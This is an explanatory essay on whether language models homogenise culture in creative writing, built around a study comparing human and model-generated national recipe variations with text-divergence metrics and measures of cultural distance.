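# Cultural homogenisation in the creative writing of language models, and whether words such as "authentic" or "creative" can steer it

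## How can a model's writing be too different and too alike at once?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, based on statistical patterns in its training data, a very large body of writing. People use these models to write stories, adapt recipes and draft essays, often for readers in one particular country, and researchers have begun to ask how this affects the differences between cultures. Cultural homogenisation is the loss of those differences in written work. It can happen even when each text looks novel on its own.

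Language models are often accused of homogenising culture. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews work from linguistics, cognitive science and computer science, and argues that next-word prediction favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. It also argues that the output drifts towards the norms of English-speaking, better-off populations and then influences how people write. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) reports what appears to be the opposite. Eight models were asked for national versions of dishes that human cooks had also adapted, and the models' recipes mostly differed more from the original dish than the human ones did.

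A model's writing can be both too different and too alike, because the two complaints rest on different comparisons. Carichon and colleagues count the extra divergence as part of a failure to represent cultures, even though a homogenising model might be expected to stay close to the standard recipe.

### Distance, spread and agreement

Suppose that human cooks and a model each write an Algerian, a Jamaican and a Japanese version of Moroccan couscous. Morocco is the origin country, and human recipes from Morocco form the reference set, the texts against which researchers compare each version. A version's divergence measures how far its word distribution (roughly, which words it uses and how often) is from that of the reference set. It doesn't measure quality. The divergences below are made up, with the reference at 0.

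| | Algerian | Jamaican | Japanese | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cooks | 2 | 6 | 9 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Model | 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 10.5 | 1 |

The model's recipes are much further from the human references, at an average distance of 10.5 against 5.7, but they differ much less from each other, with a range of 1 against 7. A reader comparing one of them with a Moroccan cookbook would find it strange, but would find all three to be much the same dish when reading them in a row.

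Checking whether textual distance agrees with cultural distance also requires a measure of cultural distance, meaning how different two countries are in values, language, religion or geography. Carichon and colleagues use one measure for each of these. Suppose Algeria, Jamaica and Japan lie at 2, 6 and 9 from Morocco on such a scale. The textual distances for the human recipes then track cultural distance exactly. But those for the model's recipes rise by only half a unit as cultural distance rises from 2 to 6, and by another half as it rises from 6 to 9, so the model's recipes hardly separate the countries.

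The usual statistic can hide this. Carichon and colleagues measure agreement with the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how nearly two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line, however steep that line is. The model's 10, 10.5 and 11 correlate with the cultural distances at 0.997 because the order is right and the steps are roughly in proportion. But real recipes also vary for reasons unrelated to the country, and this variation obscures small steps more than large ones. If each recipe strays at random from its country's value with a standard deviation of 1, the expected correlation is about 0.94 for the human cooks and about 0.38 for the model.

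A weak correlation may therefore mean only that a model has the countries in the right order but makes the differences between them so small that noise hides them. A negative correlation is harder to explain this way. If the model's versions had come out at 11, 10.5 and 10, the mean and the range would be the same, but the correlation would be −0.997. Carichon and colleagues report weak correlations on some measures and negative ones on others.

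The toy example simplifies by putting every recipe on a single line, where texts at 10, 10.5 and 11 have to be neighbours. Real recipes differ in thousands of words at once, so three of them can each lie 10 from the reference and still be far from one another, just as three towns can all be 100 kilometres from the capital in different directions. High and even divergence therefore does not prove that the texts resemble each other. Showing that requires comparing the outputs with each other, which the recipe study does not do directly. Its nearest evidence is a count of ingredients, in which the models often use the same onion, garlic and salt whatever the cuisine.

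The evidence that models' writing is too alike comes more from other work. Sourati and colleagues, for example, collect findings of reduced stylistic variety. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) infer shared plots from stories for 193 nationalities, in which 9 to 17 per cent of the vocabulary accounts for the national differences.

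### Prompts, temperature and tuning

How much a model's outputs vary depends partly on how people use it. In the recipe study, most prompts (the text a user gives the model) follow the pattern "Create a [keyword] [nationality] version of this recipe", with a keyword such as "authentic" or "novel".

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. At 0 the model always takes the most likely word, and higher values let less likely words through. Carichon and colleagues set it to 0, so the same prompt should return the same recipe every time. Because the setting removes this variation, its absence is not evidence that the models homogenise. The relevant comparison is between the recipes returned for different countries' prompts. Raising the temperature is not much of a remedy for sameness. In the position paper *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026)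 cites evidence that it adds incoherence more than novelty.

Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of requests and suitable responses, so that it does what the user asks. Without it, a model tends to just continue the text. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's preferences between rival answers. Both Sourati and colleagues and Rios-Sialer cite studies in which training of this kind narrowed the range of what models write. Leaving out instruction tuning also has drawbacks, though. Falcon-40B, a model without it in the recipe study, often failed to follow the prompt, and 44 per cent of its cooking instructions were shorter than 50 tokens (words or fragments of words).

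### Is a distant recipe a creative one?

A recipe that diverges from a reference set may only be a bad one. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the capacity to produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable", and she includes cooking recipes among such ideas. Carichon and colleagues start from her definition, but divergence from a reference set covers only part of it.

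Of the parts of creativity, divergence captures newness best, but only loosely. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. Divergence measures newness relative to the recipes the researchers collected. A couscous dish already common in Kingston will still score as new if the reference set contains only recipes from Morocco.

Boden describes several kinds of surprising idea. An idea may be statistically unlikely, like an outsider winning a horse race. It may fit a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed, or it may have seemed impossible until someone had it. Word counts can detect unlikely ideas, but a reader has to know a style to notice an unexpected fit with it. Boden calls such styles conceptual spaces, meaning structured ways of thinking that people mostly pick up from their own culture. Her examples include styles of cooking,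 and a Jamaican couscous has to make sense in at least two of these spaces.

Counting words can't measure value. Couscous with toothpaste, for example, would score high on divergence. Boden compares pointless combinations to marbles shaken in a bag, and says the ideas need some intelligible link for the result to count as creative. Another version of her essay, the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), adds that values change over time and differ between cultures, so many disagreements about creativity are really about value. It therefore matters who judges a national version of a dish, since a high divergence score doesn't show whether anyone in Jamaica, say, would want to eat it.

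### Whose "authentic", and which "tradition"?

"Authentic" looks like an easier instruction than "creative" because it seems to refer to something that already exists. In *Food and Authenticity* (2012), the anthropologist Charles Lindholm defines authenticity as the discovery or revelation of origin or essence. His examples show that these origins can be recent. Before independence, Belize had no national cuisine and no concept of one, and its middle class preferred imported tinned sardines to "bush food". In 1985 the hosts of a state dinner served Queen Elizabeth a roasted gibnut, a wild rodent prized by the rural poor, and the British tabloids jeered that she had eaten rat. Belizeans defended the dish with pride, and restaurants now sell it as "Royal Rat". Italy's attachment to pasta as a national emblem is older, but by Lindholm's account it owes much to nineteenth-century emigrants who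 came to see themselves as pasta eaters while abroad, and to those who carried the idea home.

*How to Make a National Cuisine* (Appadurai, 1988) describes cookbooks as often the product of specialists who try to standardise the kitchen and publicise particular traditions. In Lindholm's summary of the argument, India's cookbook writers came from the mobile urban middle class and from professionals who had returned from abroad. They recorded local dishes, but they also built broad categories such as "South Indian", which lump together regional cuisines that had been distinct. This makes it harder to fault a model for writing a generic South Indian meal, since it may be reproducing, quite accurately, a category that human authors had already created.

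"Traditional" has a similar history. *The Invention of Tradition* (Hobsbawm and Ranger, 1983) collects cases ranging from the Highland tradition of Scotland to the ceremonies of the British monarchy. In the introduction, Hobsbawm uses "invented tradition" for practices, usually ritual or symbolic, that instil values through repetition and so imply a continuity with the past that he calls "largely factitious". He distinguishes tradition, which aims to stay the same, from custom, which can change as long as the change looks compatible with precedent. In a court, for example, what judges do is custom, while their wigs and robes are tradition. Everyday cooking seems closer to custom, since a cook can replace one vegetable with another and still serve what the family regards as the traditional dish. Hobsbawm does not treat every old practice as fake. He writes that nobody needs to revive or invent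 old ways that are still alive.

These words may still be useful in a prompt, but they are ambiguous. An "authentic Moroccan couscous" could be the oldest recorded version, the one served in restaurants, the one a particular family makes, or the most typical one online. An "authentic Jamaican version" of couscous is more ambiguous still, because "authentic" could refer to the couscous, which should move the recipe towards Morocco, or to Jamaican cooking, which should move it away. Carichon and colleagues avoid this second ambiguity in their main comparison of traditional with creative keywords by limiting it to recipes from the dish's origin country, but that doesn't settle whose Moroccan couscous counts as authentic.

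### When sameness is a fault

Some requests should get the same answer every time. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types according to what would make two answers usefully different. Answers should not differ on which Spanish-speaking country is largest or how many divisors 196 has, though the method of finding the number of divisors may vary. Answers about why Isaac Newton is famous can offer different factual perspectives, as long as credible sources support them. Creative writing should vary in plot, genre, setting and similar elements, not just in the vocabulary used to tell the same story. Jain and colleagues use the term "functional diversity" for differences that a user would see as meaningful for the task.

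Where a recipe request falls on this list may depend on its keyword. A request for an authentic Moroccan couscous is close to an encyclopedia question, so consistent answers are mostly a good sign. A request for a creative one is closer to creative writing. Adapting the dish for Jamaica resembles the design problems on the list, such as planning a room for comfort and low energy use, which have many solutions that can be partly checked. Little variation among answers to the same request could therefore be good in the first case but a defect in the other two. However, a user who names Jamaica and then Japan is asking for different recipes, so a model that gives nearly the same one for both has failed, whichever kind of request it was.

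Jain and colleagues checked their scheme with 22 annotators, who judged 105 pairs of responses as "same" or "different". Half of them saw the definition for the relevant task type and half saw only a general question about meaningful difference. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the scheme seems to match how people already judge difference. The study is small, and its evidence is weakest for creative writing, where annotators judged only 15 pairs and agreed least, at 74 per cent.

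In the same study, vocabulary diversity correlated with the human verdicts at 0.63 across all tasks, while AI judges working from the task definitions reached 0.90 to 0.94. On creative writing alone the gap was smaller, with 0.70 for vocabulary and 0.67 to 0.87 for the judges. Word counts, which the recipe metrics also use, evidently capture a good part of what readers mean by "different", but they can miss a feature that stays fixed while the wording changes. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse, without specifying a gender, the model defaulted to a woman in a heterosexual relationship. A vocabulary measure could rate such stories as varied, and only someone who had already decided that gender mattered would notice what they shared.

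## How can cultural divergence between recipes be measured?

Measuring how far a Jamaican couscous has moved from a Moroccan one requires many recipes for the same dish and a formula for comparing their texts. In *Crossing Boundaries*, a study of human recipes that preceded their work on language models, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2025) introduced a dataset called GlobalFusion and proposed five metrics. They then checked whether the scores of human recipes rise with the cultural distance between countries. The later comparison with models depends on that check, because missing this pattern is a fault in a model only if human recipes show it.

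### From two million recipes to 500 dishes

The recipes come from RecipeNLG, a larger collection that Bień, Gilski and colleagues (2020) built by scraping cooking websites and combining the results with an older dataset. They removed 523,040 duplicates, including near matches, and discarded recipes whose instructions were not in English. That left 2,231,142 recipes, each with a title, a list of ingredients and instructions.

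RecipeNLG has no field for a recipe's country, so Carichon and colleagues kept only the recipes whose titles named a country or nationality, which gave them 135,385 recipes from 173 countries. A title shows which cuisine the writer had in mind, but not where the writer lives or learned to cook. For example, one of the couscous variations is titled "One Pan Creamy Thai-Inspired Peanut Chicken Couscous".

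The dataset pairs dish names with origin countries. A country counts as an origin if it has at least two reference recipes and two variations for the dish, whatever the dish's history. Lasagne therefore has at least two origin countries, Italy with 109 reference recipes and Mexico with 257.

When choosing dishes, the researchers excluded "curry" as too general to count as one dish and "Red and Spicy Lentil Curry" as too specific to have foreign versions. They also left out sauces, which appear in too many other dishes, and foods such as bread, whose short ingredient lists leave little room for invention. They excluded cocktails because a bartender who changes a cocktail usually gives it a new name. Where they noticed misleading labels, they corrected them by hand. For example, they class "Indian curry" as a British dish.

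The resulting dataset has 500 dishes from 54 origin countries, with 104,710 variations in all. An average dish has about 61 reference recipes and 209 variations from 19 countries. The standard deviation of the number of references per dish is 147, more than twice the mean, so a few dishes must have hundreds of references and many have only a handful. Couscous is above average, with 167 Moroccan references and 426 variations from 35 countries.

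Some of the variations come from the origin country itself. Carichon and colleagues held back a random part of each country's recipes and treated them as new, which shows how much Moroccan couscous recipes, for example, differ from one another. They report holding back 30 per cent, but their averages of 61 recipes kept and 15 held back give about 20 per cent.

### Turning a recipe into a word distribution

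The metrics compare only the cooking instructions, not the ingredient lists, so an ingredient counts only if the instructions mention it.

The researchers reduce each text to its nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, dropping words such as "the" and "with". They then replace each remaining word with its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "chopped" and "chopping" both become "chop". This leaves about 69 words in an average reference recipe. A word's probability is its count divided by the total, so if "onion" accounts for 3 of 60 words, its probability is 0.05. For the reference set, the researchers pool all the recipes and count in the same way, which gives the word probabilities of a roughly average Moroccan couscous recipe.

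Counting words is a crude way to represent a recipe, but Carichon and colleagues chose it on purpose. They could have used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model learns for words or texts, which place related words such as "lamb" and "goat" closer together than unrelated ones such as "lamb" and "jam". But embeddings would also bring a language model's own associations into a test meant for language models, making it hard to tell whether a correlation came from the recipes or from the embeddings. Word counts avoid this problem, although they treat every pair of different words as equally unrelated.

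### A divergence worked by hand

Four of the five metrics use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It builds on an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL):

KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and mᵢ are the probabilities of word i in the distributions P and M, and the sum runs over all words. KL has an awkward property. If a word occurs in the first text but never in the second, the formula divides by zero and the divergence becomes infinite. Recipes from different countries nearly always contain such words. JSD gets round this by comparing each text with a mixture of the two, which contains every word that either of them uses:

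JSD(P, Q) = π₁ KL(P‖M) + π₂ KL(Q‖M), where M = π₁P + π₂Q

P is the reference distribution, Q is the distribution of the new recipe, and the weights π₁ and π₂ add up to 1. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reference's words are 40 per cent semolina, 30 per cent onion, 20 per cent lamb and 10 per cent cinnamon. A variation replaces the lamb with chicken and the cinnamon with allspice. Both weights are 0.5.

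| Word | Reference (P) | Variation (Q) | Mixture (M) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| semolina | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| onion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| lamb | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| chicken | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| cinnamon | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| allspice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

Lamb is twice as common in the reference as in the mixture, and log₂ 2 is 1, so its contribution is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.10. The same calculation applies to the other replaced words. Semolina and onion contribute nothing because their shares have not changed. The total is 0.30 bits, which here equals the share of the recipe that the cook replaced.

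That match holds only for complete replacement. If the cook had swapped half the lamb for chicken, the two meats would together contribute about 0.06 bits instead of 0.20. JSD therefore increases much more when a word appears or disappears than when it only becomes more or less frequent.

Carichon and colleagues define the weights as proportional to the sizes of the two texts, so one recipe compared with 61 references of similar length would get a weight of about 0.016. No variation could then score above about 0.12 bits, even if it shared no words with the references, and the couscous above would score 0.04. The maximum would also depend on the number of references, falling from 0.92 bits for a dish with two to 0.05 for one with 167. But the 2026 study by Carichon and colleagues reports average scores between 0.38 and 0.55 on the metric that uses this JSD directly, which suggests that the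 actual calculation used equal weights, as in the example. If it did use size weights, a high score would partly reflect a small reference set.

### What the five metrics detect

Uniqueness is the simplest of the metrics, since it is just the JSD between the new recipe and the pooled reference set:

Uniqueness = JSD(P, Q)

The couscous above has a Uniqueness of 0.30. Uniqueness measures how far a recipe is from the average version of the dish, which can be misleading when a dish has several established forms. Suppose half the Moroccan references are savoury, with lamb and onion, and half are sweet, with almonds and sugar. An ordinary sweet couscous would be some distance from the average of the two, even though dozens of Moroccan recipes closely resemble it.

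Difference deals with this by comparing the new recipe with each reference recipe separately:

Difference = (reference recipes whose JSD from the new recipe is at least ε) / (all reference recipes)

The threshold ε is the average distance between recipes within the reference set, calculated by taking out each recipe in turn and comparing it with the others. The ordinary sweet couscous would get a Difference of roughly one half, as it is close to the sweet recipes and far from the savoury ones. Because Difference counts the references that are farther away than ε, every recipe beyond ε from all of them scores 1, even if some are much stranger than others.

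For Newness, the researchers look at single words. They split the JSD into the amount that each word contributes:

JSDᵢ = −mᵢ log₂ mᵢ + π₁ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + π₂ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

A word counts as appearing if it is more common in the new recipe than in the references and its contribution reaches a threshold. It counts as disappearing if it is less common and its contribution reaches the threshold. Here too the researchers set the threshold by leaving out one reference recipe at a time, so a word has to stand out more than words normally do between two Moroccan recipes. They divide both counts by the number of words in the new recipe and combine the results:

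Newness = 0.8 × Appearance + 0.2 × Disappearance

In the worked example, all four replaced words would pass a threshold of 0.04 bits. Two of four words appear and two disappear, so Newness is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. At a threshold of 0.06, only chicken and lamb would qualify, and Newness would fall to 0.25. The researchers chose the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to favour new terms. Adding Scotch bonnet peppers to a couscous therefore counts four times as much as leaving out the cinnamon, though a Moroccan cook might object more to the missing cinnamon.

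The remaining two metrics deal with combinations of words. A cook who knows lamb, onion and apricots may still find it odd to see the apricots fried with the onion. To capture this, Carichon and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, v) = log [p(w, v) / (p(w) p(v))]

If "preserved" and "lemon" each have a probability of 0.05 and occur independently, the pair has a probability of 0.0025. If the pair's actual probability is 0.02, it occurs eight times as often as expected, and its PMI is log₂ 8 = 3. Two words count as near each other if they fall within a window of three words.

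New Surprise counts the combinations that the reference set does not contain:

New Surprise = (1/N) Σ δᵢⱼ

For each pair of words in the new recipe, δᵢⱼ is 1 if the pair has a positive PMI there but no association in the references, or if the references lack the words altogether. Otherwise it is 0. Carichon and colleagues define N as the number of distinct words, which could push the score above 1, but their published averages are below 1, so the score is easiest to read as a share of pairs. A single new ingredient can create several new pairs. Chicken, for example, may appear next to onion, semolina and "simmer". New Surprise therefore partly measures new ingredients, and it gives more weight to those that the instructions mention in several places.

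Divergent Surprise leaves new words out. It covers only the K words that the new recipe shares with the references, and compares the company each of them keeps:

Divergent Surprise = (1/K) Σ JSD(PMI of word k in the references, PMI of word k in the new recipe)

This measure would give cinnamon a low score if both recipes paired it with lamb, and a high score if the new recipe paired it with sugar and milk instead. It comes closest to detecting a familiar ingredient in an unfamiliar role.

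Carichon and colleagues argue that the five metrics measure different things, and the correlations between them mostly support this. The highest is 0.459, between the two Surprise metrics. Newness has a correlation of less than 0.1 with both Uniqueness and Difference. Uniqueness and Divergent Surprise are negatively correlated (−0.325), which the researchers attribute to vocabulary, because a recipe with more varied words tends to lie closer to the pooled average while also containing more unusual combinations. But low correlations don't prove that each metric measures a real kind of novelty, because a metric that picked up mostly noise would also correlate weakly with the others. This is one reason to compare all five with something outside the text.

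### Four distances between countries

For that comparison, Carichon and colleagues used four existing measures of cultural distance. The first is based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses the survey to place each country on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The measure is the straight-line distance between two countries on the map.

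Research on trade has produced separate scales for language and religion. Dow and Karunaratna (2006), in *Developing a multidimensional instrument to measure psychic distance stimuli*, tested indicators of this kind against trade flows among 38 nations. The language scale rates the distance between two countries' closest major languages, from 1 (the same language) to 5 (languages from different families). A language counts as major if more than a fifth of the population speaks it or if it has special official status. English is therefore a major language of India, and India and Britain get the lowest possible language distance. The religion scale runs from 1 (the same denomination or sect) to 5 (different families of religion).

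The easiest measure is the geographic distance between capitals in kilometres, but it can mislead. Mexico and the United States share a long border and a good deal of cooking, yet their capitals are about 3,000 kilometres apart.

The four measures often disagree about which countries are close. Morocco and Indonesia, for example, are both overwhelmingly Sunni Muslim but lie on different continents and have unrelated main languages. There is therefore no single ranking of countries for the recipes to match, and a metric can correlate with one distance but not with another.

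### How closely human recipes follow cultural distance

Human recipes diverge more when they come from culturally more distant countries, but the link is weak. New Surprise tracks cultural distance best, with Pearson correlations from 0.158 for values to 0.274 for religion. The table gives the squared correlation for each metric on its own, as a percentage. This is the share of the variation in the metric that a straight-line relation with cultural distance accounts for.

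| | Values | Geography | Language | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Surprise | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Difference | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Uniqueness | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Divergent Surprise | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Newness | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the religion column, Carichon and colleagues report 2.2 for New Surprise and 7.5 for Divergent Surprise. The two numbers seem to be swapped, since 0.274 squared is 0.075, so the table here lists 7.5 for New Surprise and 2.2 for Divergent Surprise.

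In recipes written by humans, Newness accounts for almost none of the variation in cultural distance, and where the two are related, the relation is mostly slightly negative. A high Newness score therefore indicates almost nothing about how foreign such a recipe is.

Carichon and colleagues also combined the metrics in a regression, a statistical model that predicts each cultural distance from several quantities at once. They added the recipe's relative length, the variety of its vocabulary and its share of new ingredients. The regression explained between 5.4 and 14.5 per cent of the variation, with the highest figure for religion. The three added quantities account for some of this, so even the highest figure overstates how much the metrics explain.

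In a further analysis, new ingredients accounted for about three quarters of the link between New Surprise and geography. Recipes from distant places contain unfamiliar word pairs largely because they contain unfamiliar foods, which may reflect what grows or sells there more than differences in cooking style. New ingredients accounted for only about 3 per cent of the link between New Surprise and the values map. Something else in the instructions varies with values, but the analysis doesn't identify it. It could be technique, or the way different groups of writers describe the same technique.

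### What a weak correlation can support

Nearly all of these correlations are statistically significant, but with about 105,000 recipes, even a correlation of 0.006 passes the usual 5 per cent test. The test also wrongly assumes that the recipes are independent of one another. All Jamaican versions of couscous, for example, share the same cultural distance from Morocco, so the 426 couscous variations supply at most 35 different values on each scale. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the tiny p-values imply.

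Given two random variations, a guess that the one with the higher New Surprise comes from the more distant country would be right about 55 per cent of the time for distance in values and 59 per cent for distance in religion, compared with 50 per cent by chance. These figures are derived from the correlations and assume that scores and distances follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. The metrics are therefore too imprecise to judge whether a particular recipe is a convincing Jamaican adaptation, and a product team could not sensibly use them to accept or reject single outputs.

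Averaging thousands of recipes by country would remove much of the noise that individual cooks and websites add, and the correlation may well be stronger across country averages than across individual recipes. It is therefore reasonable to test whether a large batch of model recipes shows the same upward slope as a large batch of human ones. But the correlation in human recipes is already weak, so a fall from 0.16 to 0.05 in a model's recipes is a small loss.

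It is also unclear what produces the slope. The variations include recipes from the origin country, which lie at or near zero on every scale. If the correlations included those recipes, part of the effect may come from the contrast between Moroccan and foreign couscous. In that case, the metrics would separate domestic recipes from foreign ones without necessarily placing Algerian couscous closer to Moroccan couscous than Japanese couscous is.

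A weak correlation between the text metrics and the cultural distances could come from a flaw in either measure. The text metrics may miss most of what is cultural about a recipe, as Carichon and colleagues partly concede when they note that instructions can't convey taste, shape or size. Or the cultural distances may be poor measures of culture.

### Objections to cultural distance

The long literature on the second possibility comes mostly from international business, where researchers use cultural distance to explain how companies invest and perform abroad. *Cultural Distance Revisited* (Shenkar, 2001) examined the concept's hidden assumptions and challenged both its theory and its measurement. Some twenty years later, according to *Toward a more in-depth measurement of cultural distance* (2022), researchers were still using the same metric and often getting contradictory results. GlobalFusion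 uses other measures, but they rest on several of the same disputed assumptions.

All four distances are symmetric, so Morocco is as far from Jamaica as Jamaica is from Morocco. But people's experience of a cultural gap can depend on the direction they cross it in. *Cultural distance asymmetry in expatriate adjustment* (Selmer, Chiu and Shenkar, 2007) compared German expatriates in the United States with American expatriates in Germany. The Germans had adjusted better, both socially and psychologically, even after the researchers controlled for length of stay. Recipes could easily show a similar imbalance. If Mexican cooks changed Italian lasagne a great deal while Italian cooks left Mexican lasagne nearly alone, no symmetric distance could match both changes.

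Another assumption is that a country has one culture. India is a single point on the values map, even though cooking in Kerala differs from cooking in Punjab. Kostova and Beugelsdijk (2021), in *Integrating Diversity into Distance Research for Added Rigor, Parsimony, and Relevance*, agree with critics who reject this assumption. The problem is worse for food than for many other subjects, because regional dishes often cross borders. A cook in northern Mexico may have more in common with one in Texas than with one in Yucatán.

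The distances may not measure the same thing from every starting point. *Is Distance the Same Across Cultures?* (2014) argues that the meaning of a cultural distance depends on the country it is measured from. GlobalFusion pools distances from 54 starting points into one correlation. If distance from Morocco mostly reflects religion and distance from Italy mostly reflects wealth, the pooled correlation could be weak even if recipes follow a sensible pattern for each starting point.

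Pearson correlation measures linear relationships, and the relationship between distance and differences in recipes also seems unlikely to be linear. A cook may lose access to the usual ingredients within the first thousand kilometres, and distance far beyond that may make no further difference. None of the four scales records migration, colonial rule or the spice trade, which probably explain more about why British cooks make curry than the values map does.

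Few of these critics want to abandon the idea of cultural distance. *Distance without direction* (2012) calls for researchers to allow for asymmetry and to think harder about how distance produces its effects, to make the concept more useful. *Beyond WEIRD Psychology* presents a better measure, which applies the fixation index, a statistic from evolutionary theory, to the World Values Survey. The index compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so it accounts for disagreement inside a country, which a single point on a map leaves out. Rerunning the recipe correlations with such a measure would show whether they are weak partly because of how distance was measured.

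These objections weaken the human correlations more than they weaken the comparison between humans and models. Carichon and colleagues use the same countries and the same distances for both, so a flaw in the distances affects both. If divergence rises with distance in human recipes and falls in model recipes, flaws in the distances alone can't easily explain the contrast. They could still hide a model's successes. A model that had learned how ingredients travelled between cuisines might adapt a dish sensibly and show no correlation with any of the four distances.

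## Do language models diverge more than human cooks?

In *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, Carichon and colleagues applied the same five metrics to recipes from eight language models. The models' recipes diverged more from the references than human recipes did on nearly every metric, and their divergence had little to do with the cultural distance between countries. On New Surprise, the metric that tracks cultural distance best in human recipes, the models' divergence fell as cultural distance grew.

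### 1.3 million generated recipes

For each dish, the researchers asked every model for a version from each country that has a human version in GlobalFusion, such as the 35 countries with a couscous. In the basic prompt, they named the dish and a nationality and asked for a title, a list of ingredients and cooking instructions, all in English. The instructions had to be clear and concise and use only the listed ingredients. The prompt ended with "Title:" so that the model would start on the recipe at once.

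The researchers also varied this request. Some prompts contained one of ten keywords, such as "authentic" or "novel". Others defined the keyword, or told the model that it was knowledgeable about the country's culture and history. By the paper's description, this gave 44 recipes for each pair of dish and country. Since the temperature was 0, the 44 recipes differ only because the prompts do. They resemble one cook's answers to 44 similar requests, whereas the human recipes come from many writers. The researchers also set a repetition penalty of 1.4, which makes a model less likely to repeat words it has already used.

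The eight models produced about 1.3 million valid recipes. Six of them produced between 189,000 and 197,000 each, Falcon-40B about 117,000, and Orion-14B-Chat only about 23,000. The design implies roughly 420,000 per model (500 dishes, an average of 19 countries per dish, and 44 recipes per country), and Carichon and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. Since six quite different models produced nearly the same number, the researchers probably ran fewer prompts than the description suggests, rather than discarding half of the output.

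At least 95 per cent of each model's recipes were in English, as requested, but all the models had trouble following the rule about ingredients. They often listed ingredients without using them properly in the instructions. This was worse for foreign versions of a dish, where some models properly used fewer than 20 per cent of the ingredients they listed. Listed ingredients that are never used in the recipe do not add to a model's divergence scores.

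### An excess on every metric

The simplest comparison involves no cultural adaptation. A model writes a Moroccan version of Moroccan couscous, and the researchers compare its score with the scores of human Moroccan recipes they held back from the reference set. If the model wrote like another Moroccan cook, the scores would be about equal. But the models scored higher than the human cooks on all five metrics, with Falcon-40B as a partial exception. The gap was largest for Newness and smallest for Uniqueness and, apparently, Divergent Surprise (the paper just says "divergence").

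The models therefore diverge too much even when they aren't asked to adapt anything. At least some of the excess divergence must come from how they write recipes in general rather than from how they portray other countries.

Carichon and colleagues express the excess as a rate of increase over the human score, which makes the metrics hard to compare. The table instead shows the models' own scores, as averages calculated from the paper's results for seven creative keywords, with domestic and foreign versions of the dishes combined.

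| Model | Newness | Uniqueness | Difference | New Surprise | Divergent Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.006 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.005 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.008 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.009 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Phi-4 multimodal | 0.005 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
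| Orion 14B Chat | 0.036 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.037 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Newness scores are tiny. If even Phi-4, which scores 0.005, exceeds the human cooks, the human average must be about 0.005 or lower. A model could then double the human score by scoring a few thousandths higher, so the large percentage excess on Newness may amount to very few words per recipe.

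Difference has the opposite problem, because its human baseline is already high. Its threshold is the average distance between reference recipes. Roughly half of all pairs of Moroccan recipes should be farther apart than that, so an ordinary Moroccan recipe should score about 0.5. The maximum is 1, so no model can exceed the human score for domestic recipes by much more than 100 per cent. Six of the eight models score 0.95 or more, and the two Qwen models score 0.996 and 0.997 before rounding. Almost every recipe they write is farther from almost every reference than the average distance between references. The excess on this measure is therefore close to the largest possible, even though Newness shows a higher rate.

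Falcon-40B, at 0.52, scores about what an ordinary human recipe should. Carichon and colleagues don't explain its behaviour. Falcon has no instruction tuning, so it may just be continuing the prompt in the style of the web recipes in its training data. Its recipes are also very short, averaging about 61 words or word fragments, but length can't be the whole reason, because Orion's recipes average about 66 and score 0.95.

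### Why the gap is smaller for foreign versions

The models diverge more than human cooks, but on most metrics the gap is smaller when the recipe comes from another country. Carichon and colleagues attribute this to human cooks diverging more when they adapt a dish from another culture, while the models diverge about as much in both cases.

Suppose human cooks average 0.40 on Uniqueness for domestic versions of a dish and 0.45 for foreign ones, and a model averages 0.54 for both. The model's excess over the human cooks falls from 35 per cent for domestic versions to 20 per cent for foreign ones, only because the human average rises.

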